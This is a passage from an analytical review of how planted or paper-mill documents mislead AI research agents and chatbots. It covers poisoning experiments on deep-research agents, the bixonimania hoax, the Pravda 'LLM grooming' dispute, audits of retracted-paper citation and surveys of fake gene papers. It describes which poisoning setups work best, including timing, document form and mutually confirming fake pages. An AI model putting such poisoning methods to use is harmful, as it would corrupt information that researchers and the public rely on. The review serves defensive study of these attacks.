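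Without false documents, none of the reports did so. With one false document, an average of 54.7% did, across two open-source agents each tested with three models. With two to five, the figure stayed between 58% and 61%. The number of false documents had more effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, whose rate rose from 27% with one to 54% with three but did not rise further with four or five.

Flooding was hardly necessary for most of these agents, which is a problem for the simple hypothesis that errors rise steadily with the contamination share. Bin Munir and colleagues, by contrast, found that one planted text was never enough on one question set. The results probably differ because many of the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' study concerned methods, events or results that don't exist, so few genuine documents would have contradicted them directly. Narrow topics have the same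 shortage of contradicting documents. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the amount of genuine evidence, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

The form of the false documents mattered more than how many there were. Reports adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents looked like research papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing mattered most, with a rate of 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the final write-up. This may be because agents that received it earlier had time to find better sources, though a narrow topic may have none.

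Other experiments suggest that repeated searching can protect an agent. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes one in which cross-checking often diluted the influence of a single planted page. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add a page to the results of every search and make the pages support one another. A flooded narrow topic could produce the same pattern without coordination, because every search about GPR137 would return papers from the same small set.

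Popular subjects can have this problem too. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that agents researching common financial, medical and shopping questions kept returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding a short text to one of those pages could influence the answers to many questions.

Apparent agreement makes false material harder for AI agents to recognise. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 770 pages promoting invented brands among 72,039 genuine pages. They kept the number fixed and changed only the presentation, from bare claims to pages with ratings, certificates and reports that seemed to confirm one another. The ten agents became worse at recognising the false evidence as it grew more elaborate. Telling them to be cautious made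 them check more, but checking seldom led them to drop a claim they had already accepted. The study used consumer products, where agents may expect less reliable sources than in science.

The defences that Zhu and colleagues tested also worked only partly. With one of their agents, the false conclusion appeared in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Instructions to verify evidence lowered this to between 37% and 57%. The range was 20% to 58% when a second agent checked the finished report, and 15% to 62% when both defences were used. The second agent searched the same contaminated material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as support.

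Yet the models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Before the experiment, five models with web search, including the three that later ran the agents, screened the documents, and the team kept only those that all five judged misleading. The team had never published the documents, so a web search would have found no support for their claims. A true finding about an obscure gene might also have no support elsewhere.

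## Tests of public AI assistants on invented and retracted papers

Zhu and colleagues kept their false documents off the web, so their experiment can't show whether a published fake would reach the assistants people use every day. In the best-known test with published fakes, which began in early 2024, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania.

### The invented disease

A team that included the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström put two posts about bixonimania, an invented disease, on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists publish studies before peer review. A careful reader would not have believed the papers. According to Smithsonian magazine, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "lying loser", and one title amounted to "Hyperpigmentation: A Real B.S. Design". Chatbots later described bixonimania as a real disease.

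A paper in the medical journal Cureus also cited the fake research, and the journal retracted that paper on 30 March 2026. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the case in Nature in April, and the preprint server removed the two fakes the same month, about two years after they were posted. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints academia's tabloids because anything can be posted as one, and had expected AI systems to give them less weight.

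An invented term like bixonimania is the narrowest possible topic because there is no genuine research on it. The contamination share is 100% whether there is one fake paper or a thousand, as it was for the trigger phrases in the backdoor experiments. Comparing documents or reading further down the results therefore doesn't help, but a system could still reject the disease by judging the papers themselves or by noticing that no textbook mentions it.

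Until its retraction, the Cureus paper made the problem worse because it looked like independent support from a peer-reviewed journal. Since April 2026, searches for the name have returned news stories about the hoax, so a chatbot that answers correctly today may simply have found one of them.

The case shows that a handful of fakes can be enough, but without controls it doesn't show how much the topic's narrowness contributed. A chatbot might describe any plausible-sounding disease if a user asks about it as though it were real. To rule that out, the team would have needed to ask about other invented diseases that it had never published anything about. As a second control, the team could have made the same kind of false claim, in the same number of posts and preprints, about a common skin disease with thousands of genuine papers. If chatbots had repeated that claim just as often, the topic's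 narrowness would have made no difference.

A single success is more likely to make the news than a failure, but failures were more common when Guerra and colleagues counted both. The bixonimania case also can't show whether the chatbots got their information about the disease from a search or from their training data.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger case, from political propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, which some researchers attribute to deliberate seeding, also called LLM grooming, and others to data voids.

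In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that seeding false stories can influence chatbots' answers. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

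Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network's articles are written for machines. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and The Decoder notes that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. This is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the network's articles caused the false answers, because the audit didn't compare answers about the same claims with and without those articles.

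In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) make the case for data voids. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only some kinds of prompt produced these links.

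| Prompts | Answers | Answers with a link to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three on broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure details found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced links to Pravda for every kind of prompt. Links appeared only where reputable coverage was scarce, so they conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were lacking. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Those choices could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%.

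The table is one of the few comparisons of broad and narrow questions on public assistants, and it supports the hypothesis that narrow topics are easier to corrupt. But it has only three broad prompts, and the obscure prompts closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, which would have helped a search engine find those stories even if other sources had existed.

The links are also a poor indicator of errors. Only four of the 34 answers with a Pravda link used it to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers had some other origin. Nearly all the links came from Copilot, while about two-thirds of the false answers came from Gemini. The evidence therefore supports data voids much better as an explanation for which sites the chatbots cited than for why they were wrong.

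The two explanations are compatible. If flooding works only where genuine sources are scarce, a deliberate campaign would produce the pattern in the table. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. Paper mills likewise produce papers without regard to what a chatbot will find.

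Some evidence suggests, however, that a large literature on a subject doesn't keep disinformation sites out of chat assistants' citations. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chat assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources on Russia and Ukraine, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Few subjects get more coverage than that war, though the individual questions could still have been narrow. Lawfare, a site about law and security, describes NewsGuard tests in which chatbots did well on the killings in Bucha, which journalists had covered thoroughly, and badly where credible coverage was thin.

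### Newer chatbots and fresh falsehoods

Chatbots seem to have improved since then. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025 (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true. One of the latter asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half in the 2025 audit. The stories and scoring differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

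NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. The comparison also matters for scientists, who would still need a way to find papers if they stopped using AI assistants.

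Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse, according to a working paper that NPR describes. This is the finding closest to the hypothesis, under which errors should increase as the share of contaminated sources rises. Wack and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. But a false claim about a little-studied gene probably won't attract fact-checkers the way well-known falsehoods do.

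Google objected that questions like these are rare and don't represent normal use. That is fair for the average user, but every question about a narrow topic is rare. Errors persist in less prominent models too. Euronews (2026) reported in July that output from the French model Mistral Small 3.2 had supported a recurring pro-Kremlin claim that President Zelenskyy was involved in cryptocurrency mining.

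A larger audit could help separate the effect of a data void from the effect of matching words. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, by Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues, describes sending chatbots about 10,000 automated prompts made from Pravda headlines, some verbatim and some reworded. If the links to Pravda disappear when the headlines are reworded, then matching words explain much of the effect. The abstract reports no results.

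### Whether models know that a paper was retracted

Retracted papers make a better test for science, because journals have already declared them unreliable and testers can look up which ones they are. In August 2025 Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues published a study of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted serious concerns. For each paper, they gave ChatGPT the title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the paper's quality.

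*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* (Khedkar) describes two tests of ChatGPT using GPT-4o mini, a small model even at the time. In the first, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 reports on such articles. Most gave the articles high scores, and none mentioned a retraction or the specific concerns, though five noted that the research was part of a controversy. The researchers deliberately didn't ask about retractions because an ordinary user wouldn't. In the second test, they asked whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. ChatGPT called them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false only 1% of the time.

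A model might be able to identify a retracted paper when asked, but not mention the retraction otherwise. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this by asking three models directly about 161 retracted papers. The models ran offline, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training. The papers had all attracted wide attention, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

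| Model | Retracted papers it recognised as retracted | Retracted papers it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

The models had their best chance of catching retractions with these papers, and would presumably do worse with a little-publicized retraction on a narrow topic. Combining the three models' answers would have raised the number of retracted papers caught only from 29 to 36, because all three missed the same 125. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it usually got the reasons wrong.

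False claims of retraction were rare. Thelwall asked the models the same question about some 34,000 unretracted papers and found 55 such claims among about 49,000 usable answers. Some of the 55 included a detailed but invented retraction notice.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than almost anyone, and 50 of his papers that have not been retracted. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, which suggests that they were partly guessing from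 his reputation. Chatbots can't guess this way when a paper on a narrow topic is by an unknown author.

### Whether research tools still use retracted papers

AI tools with a search engine can look up whether a paper has been retracted. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) tested four such tools in June 2025 with questions about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction.

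Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, the tool cited five of the papers, down from 18. Few changes to AI tools in this field have had such a clear before-and-after result, and the improvement came from better records rather than a better language model.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly because it didn't find them, so its low count doesn't necessarily mean that it was careful.

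Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest audit, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, testing free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five very recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked the tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They counted vague answers such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

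| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which companies market for research, did worst. In topic overviews, they included a retracted paper without a warning 44% of the time, compared with 26% for the general chatbots. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on their own databases that aren't updated often enough. A tool with better coverage of the literature also has more chances to include a retracted paper, which may explain part of the difference. The team separately tested OpenEvidence, a medical tool for health professionals, on the 13 papers in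 its field and reports that it handled only two perfectly.

The team judged that the tools handled the most cited retracted papers as badly as the newly retracted ones. The first group included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper behind the MMR vaccine scare and a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19. Those topics have huge literatures, so plenty of genuine research doesn't guarantee that a tool will notice a retraction. However, the comparison is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because one group had only five papers and the groups differed in age as well as fame. The audit also didn't measure whether the rest of the overview would have corrected the reader, as it probably would for vaccines and autism.

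### A famous retraction and a quiet one

The librarian Aaron Tay made a more direct comparison in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Tay first tested several tools on a 2020 Nature Communications paper about mentorship in science, whose retraction caused a public argument. He then tested a second 2020 paper, whose retraction in June 2021 led to only one post on Retraction Watch and one comment on the review site PubPeer. No other journal article mentioned it. For both papers, Tay usually turned the title into a question. Judging by the models involved, the tests date from around 2025.

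| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Mentioned it | Mentioned it |
| Gemini Deep Research | Mentioned it | Mentioned it |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Mentioned it | Used the paper without a warning |
| Undermind | Used the paper without a warning | Mentioned it |
| Primo Research Assistant | Used the paper without a warning | Used the paper without a warning |
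| Elicit | Mentioned it | Did not find the paper |
| SciSpace | Used the paper without a warning | Found the paper only after heavy filtering |
| scite assistant | Used the paper without a warning | Used the paper only when Tay forced it to |

Four of the eight tools used the famous paper without a warning, and only two did so with the quiet one in a normal search, so the table doesn't really support Tay's conclusion that the tools did much worse on the quiet retraction. Obscurity protected the user by making the paper harder to find. Tay speculates that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the famous paper overcame this penalty because other authors had cited it more than 40 times. On a narrow topic with few other papers to rank above it, even a heavily penalised paper might appear in the results.

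The tools in the comparison detected retractions in different ways. Ai2 ScholarQA apparently relied on later papers that criticised the famous study, and the less famous one had no such papers. Undermind succeeded when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and failed when it didn't, regardless of how famous the paper was. The two Deep Research tools found the Retraction Watch post on the open web.

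A tool that relies on later papers to identify retractions can miss them on a narrow topic, because those later papers may never be written. Obscurity makes no difference to a tool with accurate retraction records. Tay's test used only one paper of each kind, so it can illustrate this effect but not measure it. The test also compared retractions by how well known they were, which differs from how much research exists on their topics. A better test would use a few hundred retracted papers and count the genuine studies on the same question for each.

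### Where the warning gets lost, and what tools do now

Tay found that scite's ordinary search labelled the retracted paper correctly, but its assistant summarised it without mentioning the retraction. To warn readers, a tool has to pass the label from its index to the language model along with the passage, and then include it in the answer.

AI assistants can also miss a retraction when they have the paper itself. Tay gave several tools a copy of a retracted paper with a large "RETRACTED" stamp across each page, and they summarised it without a warning. They often missed the stamp unless Tay asked about it. In MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre looked up a breast cancer paper that a journal had retracted in May 2025. SciSpace still offered the original file, which didn't mention the retraction.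 When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat function about a retraction, it answered only that the paper didn't discuss one.

Some companies now remove retracted papers before the language model can use them. According to Clarivate's *Retraction awareness*, its Web of Science Research Assistant excludes retracted papers from its answers, and its reference manager, EndNote, warns users who cite one. Tay found that Scopus AI also filtered out the famous paper. Ai2 told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.

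Elicit told the magazine that it removed papers marked as retracted in the research catalogue OpenAlex, and that it was still gathering other sources. Elicit's (2026) update log, which runs to 30 September 2026, has no heading about retractions, though the company may have improved its filter without announcing it. Its main product is now a research agent that also searches the web and users' saved papers. A filter on Elicit's own index might not catch a paper that a user saved before its retraction.

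Filtering also depends on the quality of the list. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, warns that its database isn't comprehensive, because people have to compile it by hand. Publishers mark retractions in different ways, and unmarked copies remain on preprint servers and personal websites. All the retraction audits above tested models or tools that their makers have since replaced or updated. Chatbots that routinely search the web should now do better than the 2025 results, at least when a retraction notice is easy to find.

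### A missing flag and a failure to judge the paper

A program can check whether a paper has been retracted by looking up its identifier, and this works as well for papers on a gene that three laboratories study as for papers on a famous drug. Catching retracted papers is mostly a matter of data and software, as the improvement at Consensus showed. But most unreliable papers, including most of the gene papers that Park and colleagues identified, have no retraction notice, so these checks address only a small part of the problem.

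An AI system would have to judge those papers itself, and retraction audits are a poor test of whether it can. A title and abstract rarely contain any sign that the authors invented their data, so a human expert might also have given high scores to many of the papers in Thelwall's first study. A retracted paper's findings can even be true, for example if the journal withdrew it for plagiarism.

In a fairer test of judgement, Thelwall's 2026 study gave the three models the full text of thousands of published papers from eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors in its methods. GPT OSS 120B flagged such errors in 58% to 95% of the papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 27B in 97% or more. A manual check of 30 papers found that some of the supposed errors were wrong and others were trivial. Only two papers had supposed errors that were plausible problems with the research.

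A warning is of little use if nearly every paper gets one. If a model warned about every fake and 95% of genuine papers, a fake would be only about 1.05 times as likely as a genuine paper to get a warning. On a topic with 10 fake and 20 genuine papers, removing every paper with a warning would leave one genuine paper on average.

Newer models may judge papers much better, especially when judging is their only task, as it was when Zhu and colleagues had models screen their false documents. The bixonimania preprints had no retraction flag for two years, so checking their retraction status during that time would have found nothing wrong. But their author's name and one of their titles were jokes, and a separate credibility check could have found plenty of warning signs.

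## Surveys of the literature: where fake papers cluster

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the false papers, but paper mills have been publishing fake papers since at least the early 2010s. Surveys of the literature show that some subjects get far more of them than others. The best-documented case is research on human genes, largely because the cancer biologist Jennifer Byrne and colleagues have spent years checking it. According to the investigative journalism network GIJN, Byrne closed her cancer laboratory in 2017 because genes she had studied for two decades had become the subject of fake papers.

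### Why human genes suit paper mills

Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, explain why genes appeal to paper mills, businesses that sell papers in bulk. Humans have about 40,000 genes, including those that don't code for proteins, and an author can plausibly study almost any of them in almost any cancer. A mill can therefore write one template and keep changing the gene and the disease.

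The experiments are also easy to fake. A typical study knocks down a gene (reduces its activity) in cancer cells and measures how the cells grow. The results are a few small sets of numbers and some images, which anyone can invent with ordinary software. Faking a study of the whole genome may take as much work as doing one. Real laboratory work on a gene can take years, while the slowest step for a paper mill is probably waiting for peer review.

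Peer review is a weak barrier to fake papers on obscure genes, because journals are short of referees and few referees may know much about such genes. Byrne and colleagues found 204 retracted cancer papers whose retraction notices mentioned a paper mill, undisclosed outside help or the sale of the paper. Of these, 167 (82%) were about human genes.

Mills also have a reason not to publish too many papers on one gene, because similar papers attract attention when they appear together. Byrne and colleagues therefore expect mills to spread their output over many topics, authors, journals and years. A mill might use one template to produce thousands of papers, but only a handful on any one gene. Those few could still be a large share of what an AI system finds when a scientist asks about that gene.

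### Checking sequences against their claimed targets

The survey by Park and colleagues looked for a kind of error that software can detect. Gene experiments use short, custom-made pieces of DNA or RNA. Some reduce a gene's activity, some help measure it, and some serve as controls that should match no human gene. Papers list each piece's sequence with its stated target.

The team's tool, Seek & Blastn, extracts the sequences and these statements from a paper. It then runs each sequence through Blastn, a standard program that compares it with known genes. The tool flags the paper if Blastn finds no match for a sequence described as targeting a gene, or finds a gene that matches a control described as matching nothing. The team then checked all of the more than 13,700 sequences in the flagged papers by hand and judged 1,535 to be wrong. Of these, 1,030 matched a different gene or target from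 the one claimed, 416 matched nothing in humans, and 89 were controls that matched a gene.

| Papers | Screened | Flagged by the tool | With a wrong sequence | Share of screened papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knocking down one of 17 genes in cancer cells | 174 | 144 | 75 | 43% |
| miR-145, a short RNA that regulates genes | 163 | 50 | 31 | 19% |
| The cancer drugs cisplatin and gemcitabine | 258 | 100 | 51 | 20% |
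| The journal *Oncology Reports*, 2014–2018 | 3,778 | 1,709 | 436 | 11.5% |
| The journal *Gene*, 2007–2018 | 7,399 | 742 | 128 | 1.7% |

Park and colleagues report higher rates for two of these sets, 62% for miR-145 and 51% for the drugs, because they divide by the number of flagged papers. The comparable rate for *Gene* is 17%, not 1.7%. Summaries of the whole survey differ for the same reason. Byrne told the US Congress that nearly 6% of the papers had errors, while *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) gives an error rate of 21%. Both figures are based on the same 712 papers with errors, but the first is a share of all papers screened and the second is a share of flagged papers.

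Even with a common denominator, the table exaggerates how strongly bad papers cluster. The team picked most of the 17 genes because earlier work had already found suspicious papers about them. It built the miR-145 and drug sets partly by searching for papers similar to known examples, most of which had wrong sequences. The 43% therefore shows how bad a narrow topic can get, but is weak evidence about a typical one. *Gene* also publishes work on many species, and the team thinks it probably missed errors in papers on species other than humans.

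The counts could also be too low. The tool can't detect an invented experiment that lists the right sequences, and nobody checked the papers it didn't flag, which include 90% of those from *Gene*. Park and colleagues also found little overlap between their list and other lists of suspicious gene papers. If each list had caught most of the bad papers, the lists would share many entries, so many bad papers probably remain undiscovered.

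The errors in many of the 712 papers are unlikely to be honest mistakes, because the papers report results that their materials could hardly have produced. A common way to measure a gene requires two sequences that match the same gene, one at each end of the stretch to be copied. In 237 papers, one sequence of a pair matched the claimed gene and the other matched a different one. Most of these pairs should have produced nothing, yet the papers reported results as if they had worked.

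### Obscure genes and famous ones

Smaller topics were no more contaminated than larger ones in a rough test using the team's list of the 174 knockdown papers. Wrong sequences appeared in about 44% of the papers on the nine genes with eight papers or fewer, and in about 45% of the papers on the eight genes with more. Rates varied among the smaller topics. All three papers on the gene PP4R1 and five of the six on TPD52L2 had wrong sequences, but only one of the eight on ADAM8 did. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it covers only knockdown papers, not everything published on each gene.

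The genes in the problem papers included some of the most studied in cancer research, such as EGFR and PTEN, although Byrne's group had once suspected that mills would favour little-studied genes. Park and colleagues suggest that editors are more likely to accept a paper on a gene they have heard of, and that other scientists are more likely to cite it. Still, counting papers per gene would miss narrow questions about well-known genes, such as how one small RNA affects EGFR in one type of cancer.

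The knockdown papers also agree with one another. For each of the 17 genes, between 3 and 20 papers claim that the gene helps cause cancer, in up to 11 types of cancer. To a reader or an AI system that treats the papers as independent, this looks like a finding that many laboratories have confirmed in different tissues.

Wrong sequences can also keep the evidence against them from being published. A scientist who orders a sequence printed in a bad paper is likely to get a puzzling result, assume the experiment failed, and never publish it. The literature on the gene then contains the false result but not the failures to reproduce it. Park and colleagues knew of only one study in which a follow-up experiment failed and the researchers then reported a wrong sequence that Park's team also found.

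The problem papers have also entered gene databases. Of the databases that Park and colleagues searched, those on small regulatory RNAs contained the most, and errors in these papers could pass into any knowledge graph built from them. Some clinical trials had already cited papers from the survey. A program that predicts which laboratory papers clinical researchers will cite gave the problem papers an average chance of 15% to 35% of being cited, depending on the set.

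### Similar fields with very different rates

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison, between closely related areas of RNA biology that were similar in size and had all recently become more popular. It measures how often journals retracted papers in each area and how often they published errata, which correct ordinary mistakes. If one area had more retractions only because more people were checking its papers, it should have had more errata too.

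Errata were about equally common everywhere, at 1.5% to 2.5% of papers. Retraction rates were not.

| Area of research | Highest yearly retraction rate, approximately |
|---|---|
| The gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 | 0.1% |
| Transfer RNAs and cancer | 1% |
| Circular RNAs | 2.5% |
| MicroRNAs and cancer | 4% |
| Long non-coding RNAs | 4% |

Areas of similar size differed about fortyfold, so something other than size determines where mills publish. But the errata are an imperfect control. People who look for fraud may focus on microRNAs because they have found so much there before, and their work leads to retractions rather than errata.

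Richardson (2025), the lead researcher, suggests in the blog post *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* that mills prefer fields where they can quickly produce plausible papers by putting new elements into a template. For example, a mill can swap one microRNA for another in a cancer paper without changing much else.

The largest survey so far, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), searched for the templates themselves. The team trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted and linked to mills, along with an equal number of presumably genuine ones. In two tests on other papers, the model caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the genuine ones. It then flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2.6 million cancer papers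 from 1999 to 2024.

That total includes false alarms and leaves out fakes the model missed. Adjusting for these errors puts the true share at about 7% or 10%, depending on which of the two tests' error rates are used. Both figures could be too high, because the model may raise more false alarms on ordinary papers than on the genuine papers in the tests, which came mostly from elite journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese researchers.

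The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, so it may have learned to recognise a national writing style. Scancar and colleagues find it reassuring that 90% of the fakes it missed were also from China, but a biased model could have produced the same figure. Mill papers made up half of the test papers, and nearly all the Chinese papers seem to have been in that half, so roughly 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese. The small number of false alarms is better evidence against this bias, but it is limited because few of the genuine papers came from China.

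Fakes seem to cluster by type of cancer as well. The model flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer, 21% on bone cancer and 20% on liver cancer, compared with 10% to 15% for most other types. These three fields range from about 39,000 papers for bone cancer to 137,000 for liver cancer, so the rate doesn't simply rise as a field gets smaller. Stomach and liver cancer are common in China, which could explain some of the difference. The two cancers also account for a large share of misidentified cell lines, which are mislabelled laboratory cells.

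One such line, SMMC-7721, was the main material in a liver cancer paper with nearly 200 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026). The line's faults are well known among cancer biologists. An AI system given a list of bad cell lines could check for it automatically.

### Formulaic papers from public health data

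Some worthless papers use real data. Richardson notes that two other teams, Suchak and colleagues and Stender and colleagues, have described template papers in epidemiology. Public health surveys suit such papers because anyone can download the data and look for links between two variables. A survey that records 100 habits or exposures and 50 health outcomes gives 5,000 pairs to test, each a possible paper. If none of the links were real, about 250 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, and an author could write up those and ignore the rest.

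A paper of this kind can report real data accurately and still be wrong, so checks for reused images or faulty sequences won't catch it. It may also be the only paper on its pair of variables. An AI system asked about that pair would then have one false finding and nothing to weigh against it.

The screen of cancer papers flagged less than 2% of those in epidemiology, compared with over 10% in laboratory cancer biology. Some of that gap may exist because the model is worse at detecting fake epidemiology papers. It was trained on retracted papers, most of them about laboratory research, and epidemiology was slightly overrepresented among the fakes it missed.

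### Growth, batches and citations

Suspected mill papers are increasing much faster than the literature as a whole. Richardson and colleagues combined many experts' lists of suspected papers, 32,786 in all, and found that the yearly number doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. At those rates, the yearly number of suspected papers would increase sixteenfold in six years, and the literature would grow by about a third.

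Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of that increase could come from people looking harder. But the cancer screen applied the same test to every year and also found a long rise, from about 1% of papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Journals may have got better at rejecting fakes, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. More worryingly, mills may have switched to AI-written text that no longer resembles the old templates.

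Fake papers also come in batches. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers that shared images with at least one other paper, and the largest connected group contained 622. Papers that shared images tended to come from the same publishers at around the same time. A shared image is direct evidence that two papers aren't independent. Journals had retracted only about a third of the papers.

At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors whose records stood out handled 1.3% of all articles but 30% of the retracted ones. An AI system could use the editor's or the journal's record as a warning sign, even on a gene with only five papers. But a list of bad journals goes out of date. Richardson and colleagues followed an Indian company that guaranteed publication in a list of journals, which grew from 14 in 2018 to 86 in 2024. When a major index dropped some of those journals, the company replaced them.

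Some search systems use citation counts to rank papers, which may now make the problem worse. The team behind the cancer screen applied its model to 33,159 papers in 20 influential journals of molecular cancer research and flagged 12.3% of them. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, according to 许 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, a Chinese news report on the study. They often cited one another, and the researchers think that paper mills sell citations along with authorship. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) adds that the suspect papers had unusually few readers for their citation counts.

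Adam Day, who founded a company that supplies data on academic publishing, points out that the model wrongly flags some genuine papers and that nobody knows how much this affected the result. The researchers reply that some of the flagged papers may be genuine, but not enough to change the overall pattern. If they are right, OpenScholar could rank fakes higher because it adjusts scores for citations. The effect would be strongest on a narrow topic, where genuine papers have few citations and a mill would need to add only a few dozen citations to its own papers to overtake them.

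Citations also come from outside the mills. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers whose authors listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, an organisation linked to one suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cited these papers. An AI system that gives guidelines more weight than single studies could pick up a mill's claim from a guideline without retrieving the original paper.

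### Invented references: false material spread thinly

Language models have also added references to papers that don't exist to the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from four large collections, including the preprint server arXiv and PubMed Central, which holds the full text of biomedical papers. The researchers searched for each title in several databases. Some real references fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they measured how much the failure rate had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

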